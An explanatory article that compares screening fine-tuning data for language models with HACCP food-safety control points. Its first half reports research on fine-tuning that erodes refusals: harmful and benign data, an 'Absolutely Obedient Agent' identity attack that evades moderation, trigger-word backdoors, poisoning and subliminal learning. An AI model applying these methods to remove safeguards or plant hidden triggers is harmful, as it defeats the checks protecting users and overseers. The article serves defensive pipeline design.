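# Where to place safety checks in a fine-tuning data pipeline: what the HACCP method of food safety suggests and where it fails

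## Fine-tuning and the ways its data can undo safety training

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller data set to adapt it to a task. A firm that fine-tunes a chat model usually starts from a version that has already had safety training, which taught it to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Both kinds of training change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so fine-tuning can weaken the effects of safety training. The data that do this are sometimes plainly bad but often look fine, so whoever runs the training has to decide where in the process to check them. Food producers face the same question on their production lines. They answer it with HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a method for choosing the few steps at which a producer must control a hazard.

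### How a firm teaches a model to summarise

A firm might train a chat model to turn customer conversations into two-line summaries, using a thousand conversations with summaries written by its staff. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and SAMSum, a public collection of dialogues with summaries. They mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 dialogues to imitate a contaminated upload. After training, the model's summarising score rose from 0.34 to 0.53, but the share of harmful test requests it complied with also rose, from 4% to 98%. A firm that checked only the summaries would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of safety.

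Training works by lowering a number, the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the answers in the data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the aim of fine-tuning as finding the change in weights Δθ that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions in example i (the system prompt), uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the wanted answer. If the model gives the wanted answer a probability of one half, the example adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of one in a hundred it adds 4.6. The sum has no term for refusals. A change of weights that makes good summaries likelier and refusals rarer lowers the loss just as well as one that leaves the refusals alone.

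The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises if that weight increases slightly. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies the batch size and the learning rate, which scales the size of each move, as the decisions that most directly govern the cost and outcome of a run. Many firms use LoRA, a cheaper variant that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Each example has its own gradient, so one can examine which way it would push the model separately from its content.

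The model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding two contributions to the vector, one of which draws on earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden representation. The hidden representation of a request's last token can encode information about the whole request, such as its topic or whether it asks for something harmful.

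Refusal behaviour is a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, often in a stock sentence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines to explain how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, and its reply then opened with advice on planning the robbery. After the same amount of training on school arithmetic, it still refused. Arditi and colleagues had traced refusal to one direction in the space of a model's representations, and shifting the representations along it can switch a model between refusing and complying. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal. Either way, a model that stops refusing may still distinguish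 harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the original models' representations at the end of each request, and it separated harmful from harmless requests just as well in every fine-tuned model, including those that complied with most of the harmful ones. The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer begins.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Testers send the model a fixed list of such requests, and a second model, the judge, labels each answer. The term comes from security research, but researchers also use it when nobody is attacking the model. Names and counting rules vary between papers. Qi and colleagues report a "harmfulness rate", which counts only answers that the judge gives the worst score on a five-point scale, so their percentages are not directly comparable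 with those of Hu and colleagues.

### From the customer's file to the released model

The firm can train the model on its own machines or send its data to a provider such as OpenAI, which trains the model and sells access to the result. Either way, the work has the same six steps.

1. Receipt. The data arrive: exported chat logs, a contractor's file, a public data set, text from another model.
2. Cleaning and formatting. Staff delete duplicates and personal details, and put every example into one form, with a system prompt, a user's message and the wanted answer.
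3. Mixing. They combine the sources in chosen proportions and shuffle them. A provider can add examples of its own here, for instance of refusals.
4. Training. The weights change for the first time.
5. Evaluation. Testers measure how well the model summarises and, if they are careful, its ASR.
6. Release with monitoring. Customers use the model while the provider watches for misuse. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, met this step by accident. Partway through their tests of a fine-tuned OpenAI model, the company warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in their safety benchmark.

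Ingestion covers receipt, cleaning and formatting, and mixing, all of which happen before training changes the model's weights. If the firm finds a bad example during ingestion, it can delete that row from the file. After training, deleting the row does nothing to the weights, so the firm has to repair the model or train again. Hu and colleagues propose a different order, in which a provider trains first, tests the result, and goes back to the data only if the model fails. The provider then removes suspect examples and retrains from scratch, and rejects the job if that does not help.

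### Four hazards in the data

Real examples of harmful data are unpleasant to read, so we will use a hypothetical model whose safety training taught it only one rule, which is never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel.

In openly harmful examples, the text itself shows the rule being broken, as when the user asks who killed the colonel and the answer names the butler. A content filter, which classifies text by its meaning, should catch such examples, but how often it does depends on the filter. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, given a written policy and a scoring guide, flagged all 100. In the dialogue experiment of Hu and colleagues, filtering with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, reduced the ASR from 98% to 7%. Better filters seem able to largely solve the problem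 of openly harmful data.

Safety-degrading examples look harmless, but enough training on them can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. One might be a question about what to take on a picnic, answered with a cheerful numbered list. The term comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*. When they fine-tuned a Llama-3.1 chat model on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, its attack success rate (ASR) on one benchmark rose from 3.5% to 18.5%. With 1,000 random examples from Dolly, a similar dataset from the software company Databricks, it reached 51%. An attacker can also write such data. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out innocent requests. None of the moderation systems they tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of the ten. Hu and colleagues used 100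 examples of this kind, and Llama Guard only lowered the ASR from 75% to 53%.

Backdoor data teach a model a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. In the invented case, the data set contains many proper refusals to name the culprit, along with some requests that end in "blue teapot" and are answered with the butler's name. The trained model then refuses to name the culprit unless a request ends in those words. Qi and colleagues built a real backdoor data set from 100 harmful examples with three made-up words at the end of each request, plus 100 ordinary refusals. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to 4.2% of plain test requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with the three words attached. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that adding clean data offers little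 protection, because in its fine-tuning experiments the success of an attack depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data.

The last hazard is a trait that comes from the source of the data or from the set as a whole. If a model told to adore owls writes all thousand summaries, the model trained on them may become fond of owls even though none of the summaries mentions one. An inspector can read all thousand one at a time and find nothing. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which a love of cats passes through sequences of numbers. A trait can also come from summaries written by staff if each one is accurate but leaves out the customer's complaint. Any single omission is defensible, since a summary has to leave something out, but the trained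 model learns to omit complaints. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples such as insecure computer code produces bad behaviour on unrelated questions, belongs here too, because no single example shows how broad the damage will be.

### The 2023 finding and what became of it

Much of the concern about fine-tuning data goes back to 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned two chat models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only through the company's service, and Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

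| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ because each data set came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents, and training Llama-2 on them took five gradient steps. The Alpaca and Dolly results are more worrying because a developer with no bad intentions could produce them through routine work. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally worsened the damage from Alpaca.

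Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, measured the noise in results like these. They fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeated each run with five random seeds (the seed fixes the order of the data and other random choices), and saved 150 versions along the way. Fine-tuning on the ordinary data raised harmfulness substantially in every case, which confirms the effect, but its size was much less certain. One small Llama model, after four passes over Dolly, complied with 73% or 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. A single fine-tuned model could refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. In a further experiment, they kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself, and harmfulness rose far less. This suggests that the cause is the newness of the answers rather than further training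 itself.

A year later, the same group reported more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They trained four models, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, for five passes through the data, after which accuracy was generally at its best. Safety typically dropped during the first two passes and then recovered, and both of the larger models ended about as safe as they had started. A Llama model trained on school arithmetic scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions tended to reply to harmful requests with a single letter. The judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, although answering "B" to a request for a bomb recipe is useless and hardly dangerous.

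The largest re-test fits both Canadian studies fairly well. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned models from eight chat models and five harmless data sets. Refusals weakened in 84 of them, defined as a rise of at least 10 percentage points in compliance with harmful requests. In the main experiment, which used LoRA on seven of the chat models, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs and fine-tuning on Dolly did so in 18 of 21. Arithmetic and medical exam questions mostly did not, although arithmetic raised compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random seed changed results by up to 26 points. So general instruction data weaken refusals fairly reliably, narrow task data usually do not, and a single run is a poor guide to the size of the effect. None of these re-tests included dialogue summaries. They look more like task data, and if they act like it,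 the firm's own honest summaries are less of a risk than other material that may have got into the file.

It is still an open question which of the six steps should have a check. Besides filtering the data before training, Qi and colleagues tried mixing 100 examples of proper refusals into the 100 harmful ones. This reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model measures the effect itself, but by then the firm has paid for the training, the score varies with the seed and the judge, and a backdoor goes undetected unless a tester happens to type the trigger. Checking the data at receipt costs little and comes early, but it requires judging each example by what it might do to a model that hasn't yet been trained on it.

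## How HACCP decides where a control point belongs

HACCP began with a product for which testing at the end had become impractical: food for American astronauts.

### Food for astronauts

NASA, the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, and the food manufacturer Pillsbury worked on the first space food. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) dates Pillsbury's entry to 1959, while NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* puts it in the early 1960s. An astronaut with food poisoning would endanger the mission, so Paul Lachance, who led the food work at NASA's centre in Houston, set strict limits on bacteria. The microbiologist Howard Bauman led Pillsbury's work. Food companies at the time mostly relied on testing the finished product. The team did the same for the early Gemini flights, destroying batch after batch when it found irregularities.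 But testing food for bacteria uses it up, and according to Stier and Sperber, manufacturers had to test so much that little was left for the astronauts to eat.

The alternative came from engineering. In guidelines issued from 1963, the Apollo programme office told its contractors to identify and control every point where a critical system might fail. The guidelines drew on failure mode and effects analysis, a military technique for checking the reliability of weapons and other equipment. The office was mainly concerned with spacecraft hardware, but food also counted as critical. Lachance and Bauman therefore searched each production process for places where a hazard could enter, worked out how to prevent or remove it, and then took frequent measurements at those places. Bauman (1995), in *The origin and concept of HACCP*, credits Pillsbury with developing the basics in cooperation with NASA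 and the military laboratories, whereas NASA traces them to the Apollo guidelines.

Pillsbury began using HACCP in its ordinary business after glass turned up in its farina, a cereal that many parents fed to infants. It presented the method to the rest of the industry in 1971. Canned soup caused two deaths from botulism that summer, and the US Food and Drug Administration asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. Rules for canned food followed in 1973. The original method had three principles (analyse the hazards, find the critical control points, monitor them), and Pillsbury and later committees added four more.

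### Why samples miss rare contamination

The astronauts' food makers had run into a problem of arithmetic. Suppose that a share p of the units in a batch is bad, and an inspector tests n units picked at random. Each tested unit is good with probability 1 − p, so all n are good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad unit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the units are bad and the inspector tests 60, the chance of finding at least one bad unit is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%. The other 94% of the time, the inspector finds nothing and passes the batch. A 95% chance of finding a bad unit takes about 3,000 tests, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. When contamination is rare, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the contamination rate.

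| Share of units that are bad | Chance that 60 samples find one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | about 60 |
| 1% | 45% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 6% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | about 30,000 |

Sixty samples is a realistic number. A report from the National Academies describes a plan for processed foods in which 60 clean samples give 95% confidence that salmonella is below a set level. As the table shows, 60 samples can detect contamination with that confidence only if it affects about one unit in twenty or more. *Relevance of microbial finished product testing in food safety management* (Zwietering, Jacxsens and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of 100,000 chocolate bars, 1,000 of which carry salmonella. The 60-sample plan would pass that batch 55% of the time.

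Real tests catch contamination less often than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that contamination is evenly spread and that the test never misses. Zwietering and colleagues estimated contamination in ham from survey data on luncheon meat, in which half of the positive samples had fewer than 0.074 listeria cells per gram. At that level, a 25-gram sample would contain two cells or fewer, which a laboratory could easily miss.

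Canning shows that process control can achieve a level of safety no test could confirm. To kill *Clostridium botulinum* spores, which can survive ordinary cooking, canners hold the slowest-heating point in the can at 121°C for at least three minutes. At that temperature the number of living spores falls tenfold every 0.21 minutes, so three minutes give about 14 tenfold reductions. If every can started with 100 spores, about one can in a trillion would still contain a live one, and the world produces roughly a trillion cans a year. Sampling could not confirm a rate that low, since an inspector would have to open 95% of a batch to be 95% sure of finding a single bad can. Canners can instead check each can's heating with a thermometer and a clock, which is enough if the figures for heat and spores are right and the can is properly sealed.

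Zwietering and colleagues wrote for an industry-linked institute whose task force on food microbiology includes Nestlé, Mars and Unilever. Food companies have an interest in less testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (2022), a US government advisory body, reached much the same view in *Microbiological Testing by Industry of Ready-to-Eat Foods under FDA's Jurisdiction for Pathogens*. It considers finished-product testing generally ineffective for controlling safety, but recommends it for some foods to confirm that the controls are working and to catch catastrophic failures.

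### The seven principles

The current international version of HACCP is in Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), which belongs to the food standards programme of two UN agencies, the FAO and the WHO. Under its seven principles, a producer has to:

1. analyse the hazards and identify measures to control them;
2. determine the critical control points (CCPs);
3. set validated critical limits;
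4. monitor the CCPs;
5. decide in advance what to do when a CCP breaches its limit;
6. validate the plan, then verify that it works in practice;
7. document the procedures and keep records.

Before any of this, the producer assembles a team, describes the product and how people will use it, and draws a diagram of every production step. Someone then checks the diagram by walking the line. For example, a hypothetical plant buys raw chicken breasts, stores them cold, cuts them, and seals them in plastic bags. It cooks and chills the chicken in the bags, passes the bags through a metal detector, and sells the chicken to sandwich shops, which serve it cold.

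Much of what keeps this chicken safe is outside the HACCP plan. Clean water, hand-washing, staff training, supplier checks and traceability are prerequisite programmes, which the plant must have working before it starts on HACCP. They reduce many hazards a little, and for some businesses they are enough. HACCP is for significant hazards, which Codex Alimentarius defines as hazards that are reasonably likely to reach an unacceptable level without control and that must be controlled given the food's intended use. A CCP is a step where the producer applies a control that is essential for managing a significant hazard.

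The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If a cleaner misses a scheduled floor wash, the plant washes the floor and usually doesn't need to do anything about the chicken. But if the cooker runs too cool, the chicken may be unsafe to eat.

To know when the cooker is too cool, the plant needs a critical limit, a value that staff can measure or observe and that separates acceptable food from unacceptable food. The limit might be 74°C at the centre of the thickest piece. (Official US tables for chicken give safe combinations of time and temperature, which vary with fat content, according to Food Safety Magazine.) The plant sets the limit on temperature rather than bacteria because staff can read a thermometer at once, while a bacterial culture takes days. Codex Alimentarius generally prefers physical and chemical measurements for this reason, and recommends continuous monitoring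 where possible. If a plant checks the temperature only once an hour and finds the cooker too cool, it has to work out which of the bags cooked since the last good reading are affected.

Staff then follow the written plan. They set the affected bags aside and bring the cooker back under control. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to cook the chicken again, send it to another use or destroy it, and the plant looks for the cause so that the fault doesn't recur.

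All of this depends on 74°C killing enough salmonella. The plant must have evidence of that, called validation, before it relies on the limit. The evidence can come from published studies, official guidance, or the plant's own trial with probes in the coldest part of the cooker. Verification is the ongoing checking that follows. Someone other than the person doing the monitoring calibrates the thermometers, reviews the records, watches the work and has some of the finished chicken tested.

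A validated limit is no use if nobody keeps to it, and perfect records of the wrong temperature are no better.

Sampling is much more useful for verifying that a process works than for passing or failing single batches. The European Commission's rules for ready-to-eat foods that can support the growth of listeria call for five samples. Zwietering and colleagues estimate from published surveys that 3.2% of sliced ham in shops carries listeria. At that rate, five samples from one batch would detect it only about 15% of the time. A hundred samples from twenty such batches would have a 96% chance of detecting it, which would show the producer that the process has a problem but not which batches are safe.

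### The four questions

The seven principles leave open how to choose the CCPs. Codex Alimentarius offers a decision tree to help. The team takes one significant hazard at a time and works through these questions at each step where the hazard is relevant:

1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard to an acceptable level at this step? If yes, the step is not a CCP. If no, go to question 2.
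2. Does a specific control measure for the hazard exist at this step? If no, the step is not a CCP, and the team looks at the steps that follow. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Will a later step prevent or remove the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? If yes, that later step should be the CCP. If no, go to question 4.
4. Can this step prevent or remove the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? If yes, the step is a CCP. If no, the producer has to change the step, the process or the product.

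The Codex Committee on Food Hygiene's *Proposed Draft Decision Tree* (2021) records an objection to question 1 that if good hygiene can control a hazard, the hazard isn't significant and the team shouldn't be using the tree. The objection seems right by definition, but the drafters kept the question to make clear that prerequisite programmes are sometimes sufficient. They added in a footnote that the team should consider how significant the hazard is.

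They also removed the question of whether contamination could occur or increase at the step. Milk already contains bacteria when it arrives for pasteurisation, and heating it neither adds any nor lets them grow, so a team could answer no and wrongly conclude that pasteurisation is not a CCP. A control point belongs where the producer can control the hazard, which may be far from where the hazard entered.

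### Cooked chicken, hazard by hazard

The chicken plant has four significant hazards. The raw meat may contain veterinary drug residues, salmonella, or spores of *Clostridium perfringens*, a relative of the botulism bacterium. *C. perfringens* causes illness when people eat it in large numbers. A cutting blade may also break and leave metal in the meat. The table gives the plant's answers at the steps that matter for each hazard.

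| Hazard | Step | Q1: Prerequisites enough? | Q2: Control exists here? | Q3: Later step will do it? | Q4: Effective here? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug residues | Receipt | No | Yes | No | Yes | CCP |
| Salmonella | Receipt | No | Yes | Yes, cooking | – | Not a CCP |
| Salmonella | Cold storage | No | No | – | – | Not a CCP |
| Salmonella | Cutting and bagging | No | No | – | – | Not a CCP |
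| Salmonella | Cooking | No | Yes | No | Yes | CCP |
| *C. perfringens* | Cooking | No | Yes | Not alone | Yes, with chilling | CCP |
| *C. perfringens* | Chilling | No | Yes | No | Yes, with cooking | CCP |
| Metal | Cutting and bagging | No | Yes | Yes, metal detector | – | Not a CCP |
| Metal | Metal detection | No | Yes | No | Yes | CCP |

Drug residues are the only hazard that makes receipt a CCP. If the plant knew its farms well and trusted their records, supplier checks might be enough, and the answer to question 1 would be yes. If it buys from farms it doesn't know, it can control the hazard at receipt by demanding a certificate for each delivery and testing some of the meat. Cooking cannot be relied on to destroy the drug, and neither chilling nor a metal detector will remove it, so the plant has to stop it at receipt. Under a similar general rule in the Codex Alimentarius, a business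 should not accept material that it knows to contain contaminants that later sorting or processing would not reduce to an acceptable level. Sampling may also work fairly well here, because a farmer who doses a whole flock leaves residues in many birds. If 30% of the birds carried the drug, ten samples would have a 97% chance of finding it.

The plant could test deliveries for salmonella and reject the positive ones, so the answer to question 2 is again yes. But cooking will kill salmonella later, so under question 3 the CCP moves to the cooking step. Cold storage keeps the bacteria from multiplying but doesn't remove those already present, and cutting may spread them from one piece to another. Cooking works, and no later step could replace it, since chilling doesn't kill salmonella and the shops serve the chicken cold.

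The plant needs two steps to control *C. perfringens*. Cooking kills the active cells, but FSIS, the US agency that inspects meat and poultry, warns that spores may survive, grow into new cells and multiply while the meat cools. Fast chilling prevents this growth. FSIS's *Appendix B Compliance Guidelines* allow at most an hour and a half for the centre of the meat to cool from 130°F to 80°F (54°C to 27°C), the range in which these bacteria grow fastest, and at most five more hours to reach 40°F (4°C). Those times and temperatures can serve as critical limits.

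When controls at two steps work in combination against the same hazard, both steps are CCPs. The tree mentions this only in a footnote to question 4, which a hasty team might never reach. When assessing the cooking step, the team could answer yes to question 3 because chilling comes later and controls *C. perfringens*. But chilling only slows growth, so it keeps the numbers low only if cooking has already made them low. A yes to question 3 therefore has to mean that the later step is sufficient by itself.

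The CCP for metal fragments belongs at the end of the line. Workers can control the hazard at the cutting step by inspecting the blades every hour, but a metal detector at the end will find fragments from any blade or machine on the line. Although the detector tests the finished product, it is still a good CCP because it checks every bag without damaging it.

### A later control is often better

A plant that followed the tree would skip a possible check for salmonella at receipt and use a step three stages later. The accompanying text is even firmer that a step should not be a CCP if its control can also be used later, or if another step has its own control for the hazard. (Read literally, this would rule out both steps whenever two of them shared a hazard, which is one reason to have the rule about combinations.) HACCP therefore gives no general reason to check as early as possible, and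 a firm that wants to screen its fine-tuning data at receipt needs a better argument.

One practical reason for the preference is that the cooker treats every piece of chicken, whereas a test of raw chicken at the door checks only a sample and can miss contaminated pieces. The test also can't detect bacteria that arrive afterwards, from a worker's hands or a dirty cutting table. Similarly, Zwietering and colleagues see no need to test the raw meat for listeria when making cooked ham, as long as the plant runs its HACCP plan properly, because cooking destroys any listeria from the pork, the other ingredients or the machinery used before the oven.

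They do find some uses for testing raw materials, such as identifying which hazards are present and detecting when a supplier gets worse. Testing can matter even with a reliable cooker, because cooking reduces the number of bacteria by some factor, not to zero. A 100,000-fold reduction leaves one survivor from 100,000 bacteria, but a hundred from ten million. The plant has validated its cooking for a certain level of contamination, and checks on suppliers help keep the raw meat within that level. These checks are a prerequisite programme, and cooking remains the CCP.

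A later step also counts only if it will really happen. Codex Alimentarius gives the example of a soup mix that the maker expects people to boil, but that many are known to stir uncooked into a dip, so the maker can't count on boiling to kill the bacteria. Foods that people eat raw may have no later step that kills bacteria.

A late control point differs from end-product testing. Cooking and chilling come late in the process, but they act on all of the food, and the plant can measure whether they have worked. End-product testing is weak because it infers the state of a whole batch from a few units, and sampling at the start of the line would have the same weakness.

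### When no step is good enough

Sometimes the answer to question 4 is no. Suppose the sandwich shops ask for sliced chicken, and the plant adds a slicer after the chiller. The team must review the hazards after a change like this, and it finds that the slicer can put listeria on meat that has already been cooked. Listeria can grow in a refrigerator, and no later step will kill it. Very thorough cleaning of the slicer may control the hazard, in which case the answer to question 1 is yes and the plant needs no new CCP. If cleaning isn't enough, the plant can't solve the problem by calling the slicer a CCP, because nothing at that step reduces the listeria to an acceptable level.

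The producer has to change something. It could slice the chicken before cooking it, or heat the sealed packs again after slicing, and then repeat the hazard analysis and the decision tree. It could also stop selling sliced chicken. *HACCP Is Dead*, an article from the Institute of Food Technologists, reports that the space programme's developers looked for a CCP for every food they considered, often settling on irradiation, and left a food off the flights when they couldn't find an adequate one.

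## Where HACCP falls short in food production

Minced beef, raw chicken and lettuce reach the customer without a kill step, a processing step such as cooking that destroys a hazard already in the food. NASA could leave a food off a flight if no production step made it safe, but a supermarket can hardly do the same with these foods. Dean Cliver and William Sperber, two food scientists who admired HACCP, both objected to its use on foods like these but disagreed about the remedy.

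### Foods with no kill step

In the IFT article *HACCP Is Dead*, Cliver, a professor of food safety at the University of California, Davis, argued that HACCP had become a "hollow acronym" because the standard for a CCP had been loosened. In the space programme, a CCP had to prevent or eliminate the hazard. US regulators later made HACCP compulsory for parts of the food industry, and companies had to find a CCP for every hazard they identified. If no step eliminated a hazard, they could name one that reduced it to an acceptable level. Cliver thought this usually worked until the next outbreak.

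Cliver wanted producers to give these foods a real kill step by irradiating raw mince and poultry in the final sealed package, so that nothing could contaminate the meat again before it reached the kitchen. He blamed campaigners for frightening the public about irradiation, regulators for failing to promote it, and Congress for classing it as an additive, which complicated the safety tests.

Codex Alimentarius uses the weaker standard that Cliver rejected, and defines an acceptable level as one at which the food is safe for its intended use. This standard seems to be right, because irradiation, like canning, reduces bacteria by some factor and not to zero, so Cliver's promise of "zero-risk" mince can't be literally true. But the size of the reduction matters a great deal. A rinse that removes nine in ten bacteria still leaves a tenth of them on the food, whether or not it is called a CCP.

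The harder problem is deciding what level is acceptable. In 1996 FSIS issued a rule that required HACCP in meat and poultry plants and set limits on salmonella. *HACCP Implementation*, FSIS's report on the first year of testing, explains the limits. A plant slaughtering broilers (chickens raised for meat) passed if no more than 12 of 51 carcasses tested positive. For ground turkey the limit was 29 of 53 samples. FSIS had chosen the numbers so that a plant with the national average level of contamination would pass 80% of the time. They therefore reflected what the industry was already achieving and were little guide to how much salmonella is safe. Although they were standards for a plant's overall performance rather than critical limits at a CCP, they make Cliver's suspicion look reasonable.

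One defense of such limits is that people cook raw chicken before eating it. This relies on a kill step in the customer's kitchen, where nobody checks the temperature or keeps records.

Sperber had carried out Pillsbury's first hazard analyses for consumer products and later worked for the food company Cargill. *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table* (Sperber, 2005) argues that the method's success in food processing created false expectations for the rest of the supply chain. A dairy can pasteurise milk, but farms and kitchens have no comparable step that definitively controls the hazard. Most of what people can do there belongs among the prerequisite programmes, and Sperber wanted to call this work "Farm to Table Food Safety" rather than HACCP.

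Codex Alimentarius takes nearly the same position in practice, but adds that some hygiene measures deserve extra attention. For example, a producer should clean a mincer more strictly if people will eat the meat raw or lightly cooked. Whether hygiene is enough depends on the food. Stier and Sperber attribute most food safety failures to poor hygiene practices, especially in cleaning and the sanitary design of equipment, rather than to defects in HACCP. They meant this as a defence of HACCP, but it also means that a food protected only by prerequisite programmes depends on the part of the system that fails most often.

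The case for checking raw material is also stronger when there is no kill step. The hypothetical plant in the previous section didn't need a CCP for salmonella at receipt because it cooked its chicken, but a plant that sells raw chicken can't rely on cooking. In its *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* (2022), FSIS considered requiring tests of every flock before it entered the slaughterhouse. Each flock would have to meet a target, and the plant would have to show that its process could bring birds at that level down to a limit for the finished product. If a flock missed the target, the plant could take extra measures, such as slaughtering it at the end of the day to avoid contaminating other birds. The formal proposal of 2024 included limits for finished raw poultry, but FSIS withdrew it in April 2025 (FSIS, 2025).

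### Contamination after the kill step

A kill step protects food only from hazards that are present during that step. Meat can pick up listeria after cooking, as it could from the slicer in the chicken plant. Under the US listeria rule, a producer whose cooked meat is exposed in this way can treat the meat again to kill listeria and add something that slows its growth, do only one of these, or rely on sanitation alone.

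The Boar's Head deli meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, relied on sanitation alone. In 2024 its liverwurst caused an outbreak that made at least 61 people ill in 19 states. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), 60 of them were hospitalized and ten died. The true number of cases was probably higher because some people recover without being tested, according to CDC's *Where People Got Sick*. The company recalled more than seven million pounds of meat and closed the plant.

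FSIS names poor sanitation as a notable contributing factor and does not list undercooking among the likely causes, although it doesn't establish exactly how the listeria reached the liverwurst. Inspectors had found meat and fat from the previous day on equipment, condensation dripping onto exposed meat, and cracked floors that could hold water. *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) lists nine dates between February and July 2024 on which inspectors found product residue before the day's work began. Other records described mould, flies and leaks, and the problems went back to at least 2019.

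The plant had to restore clean conditions after each finding, which is the usual response to a lapse in a prerequisite programme. That response makes sense when a lapse has little effect on the food or when cooking comes afterwards. At Jarratt, sanitation was the only control between the cooker and the customer, so a series of small lapses amounted to the failure of an essential control. FSIS has since told inspectors to consider whether repeated findings indicate a wider breakdown.

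Product testing didn't reveal the problem either. FSIS tested the plant's products once a month, its highest routine frequency. If 1% of packages had been contaminated, a year of monthly samples would have had only an 11% chance of including a contaminated package. During the outbreak, investigators took 81 samples over two days. All 20 product samples were negative, and the only positive sample came from a pallet jack, a device for moving loads, which was moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas.

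FSIS now plans to test surfaces more regularly. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reports that inspectors will take four swabs alongside each product sample, two from surfaces that touch food and two from surfaces that don't. The programme will start in stages from January 2027. Laboratories will look for harmless species of listeria as well as the dangerous one, since both thrive in the same conditions. A positive swab from a drain can reveal where listeria is living before any reaches the meat, though it can't show which packages are unsafe. FSIS ran a pilot in three districts but hasn't published the results, so it is too early to say how well the testing works.

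### Deliberate adulteration

Hazard analysis identifies hazards that are reasonably likely to occur, based on past outbreaks and what is known about the ingredients and the process. It is not well suited to deliberate poisoning. Attacks on food factories are so rare that a team could leave them out of its plan in good faith, although one attack might harm thousands of people. Unlike Salmonella, an attacker can also study the controls and get around them, by adding poison after the chicken has left the cooker or by choosing one that survives cooking.

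For these reasons the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote a separate rule on intentional adulteration, 21 CFR part 121, which it published in 2016. The rule covers acts meant to cause widespread harm to public health. A company must carry out a vulnerability assessment, in which it considers three things at every step of its process:

- how severe and widespread the harm would be if someone added a contaminant there;
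- how easily a person could physically reach the food;
- how likely an attacker would be to succeed in contaminating it.

The company must also consider an attacker who works there.

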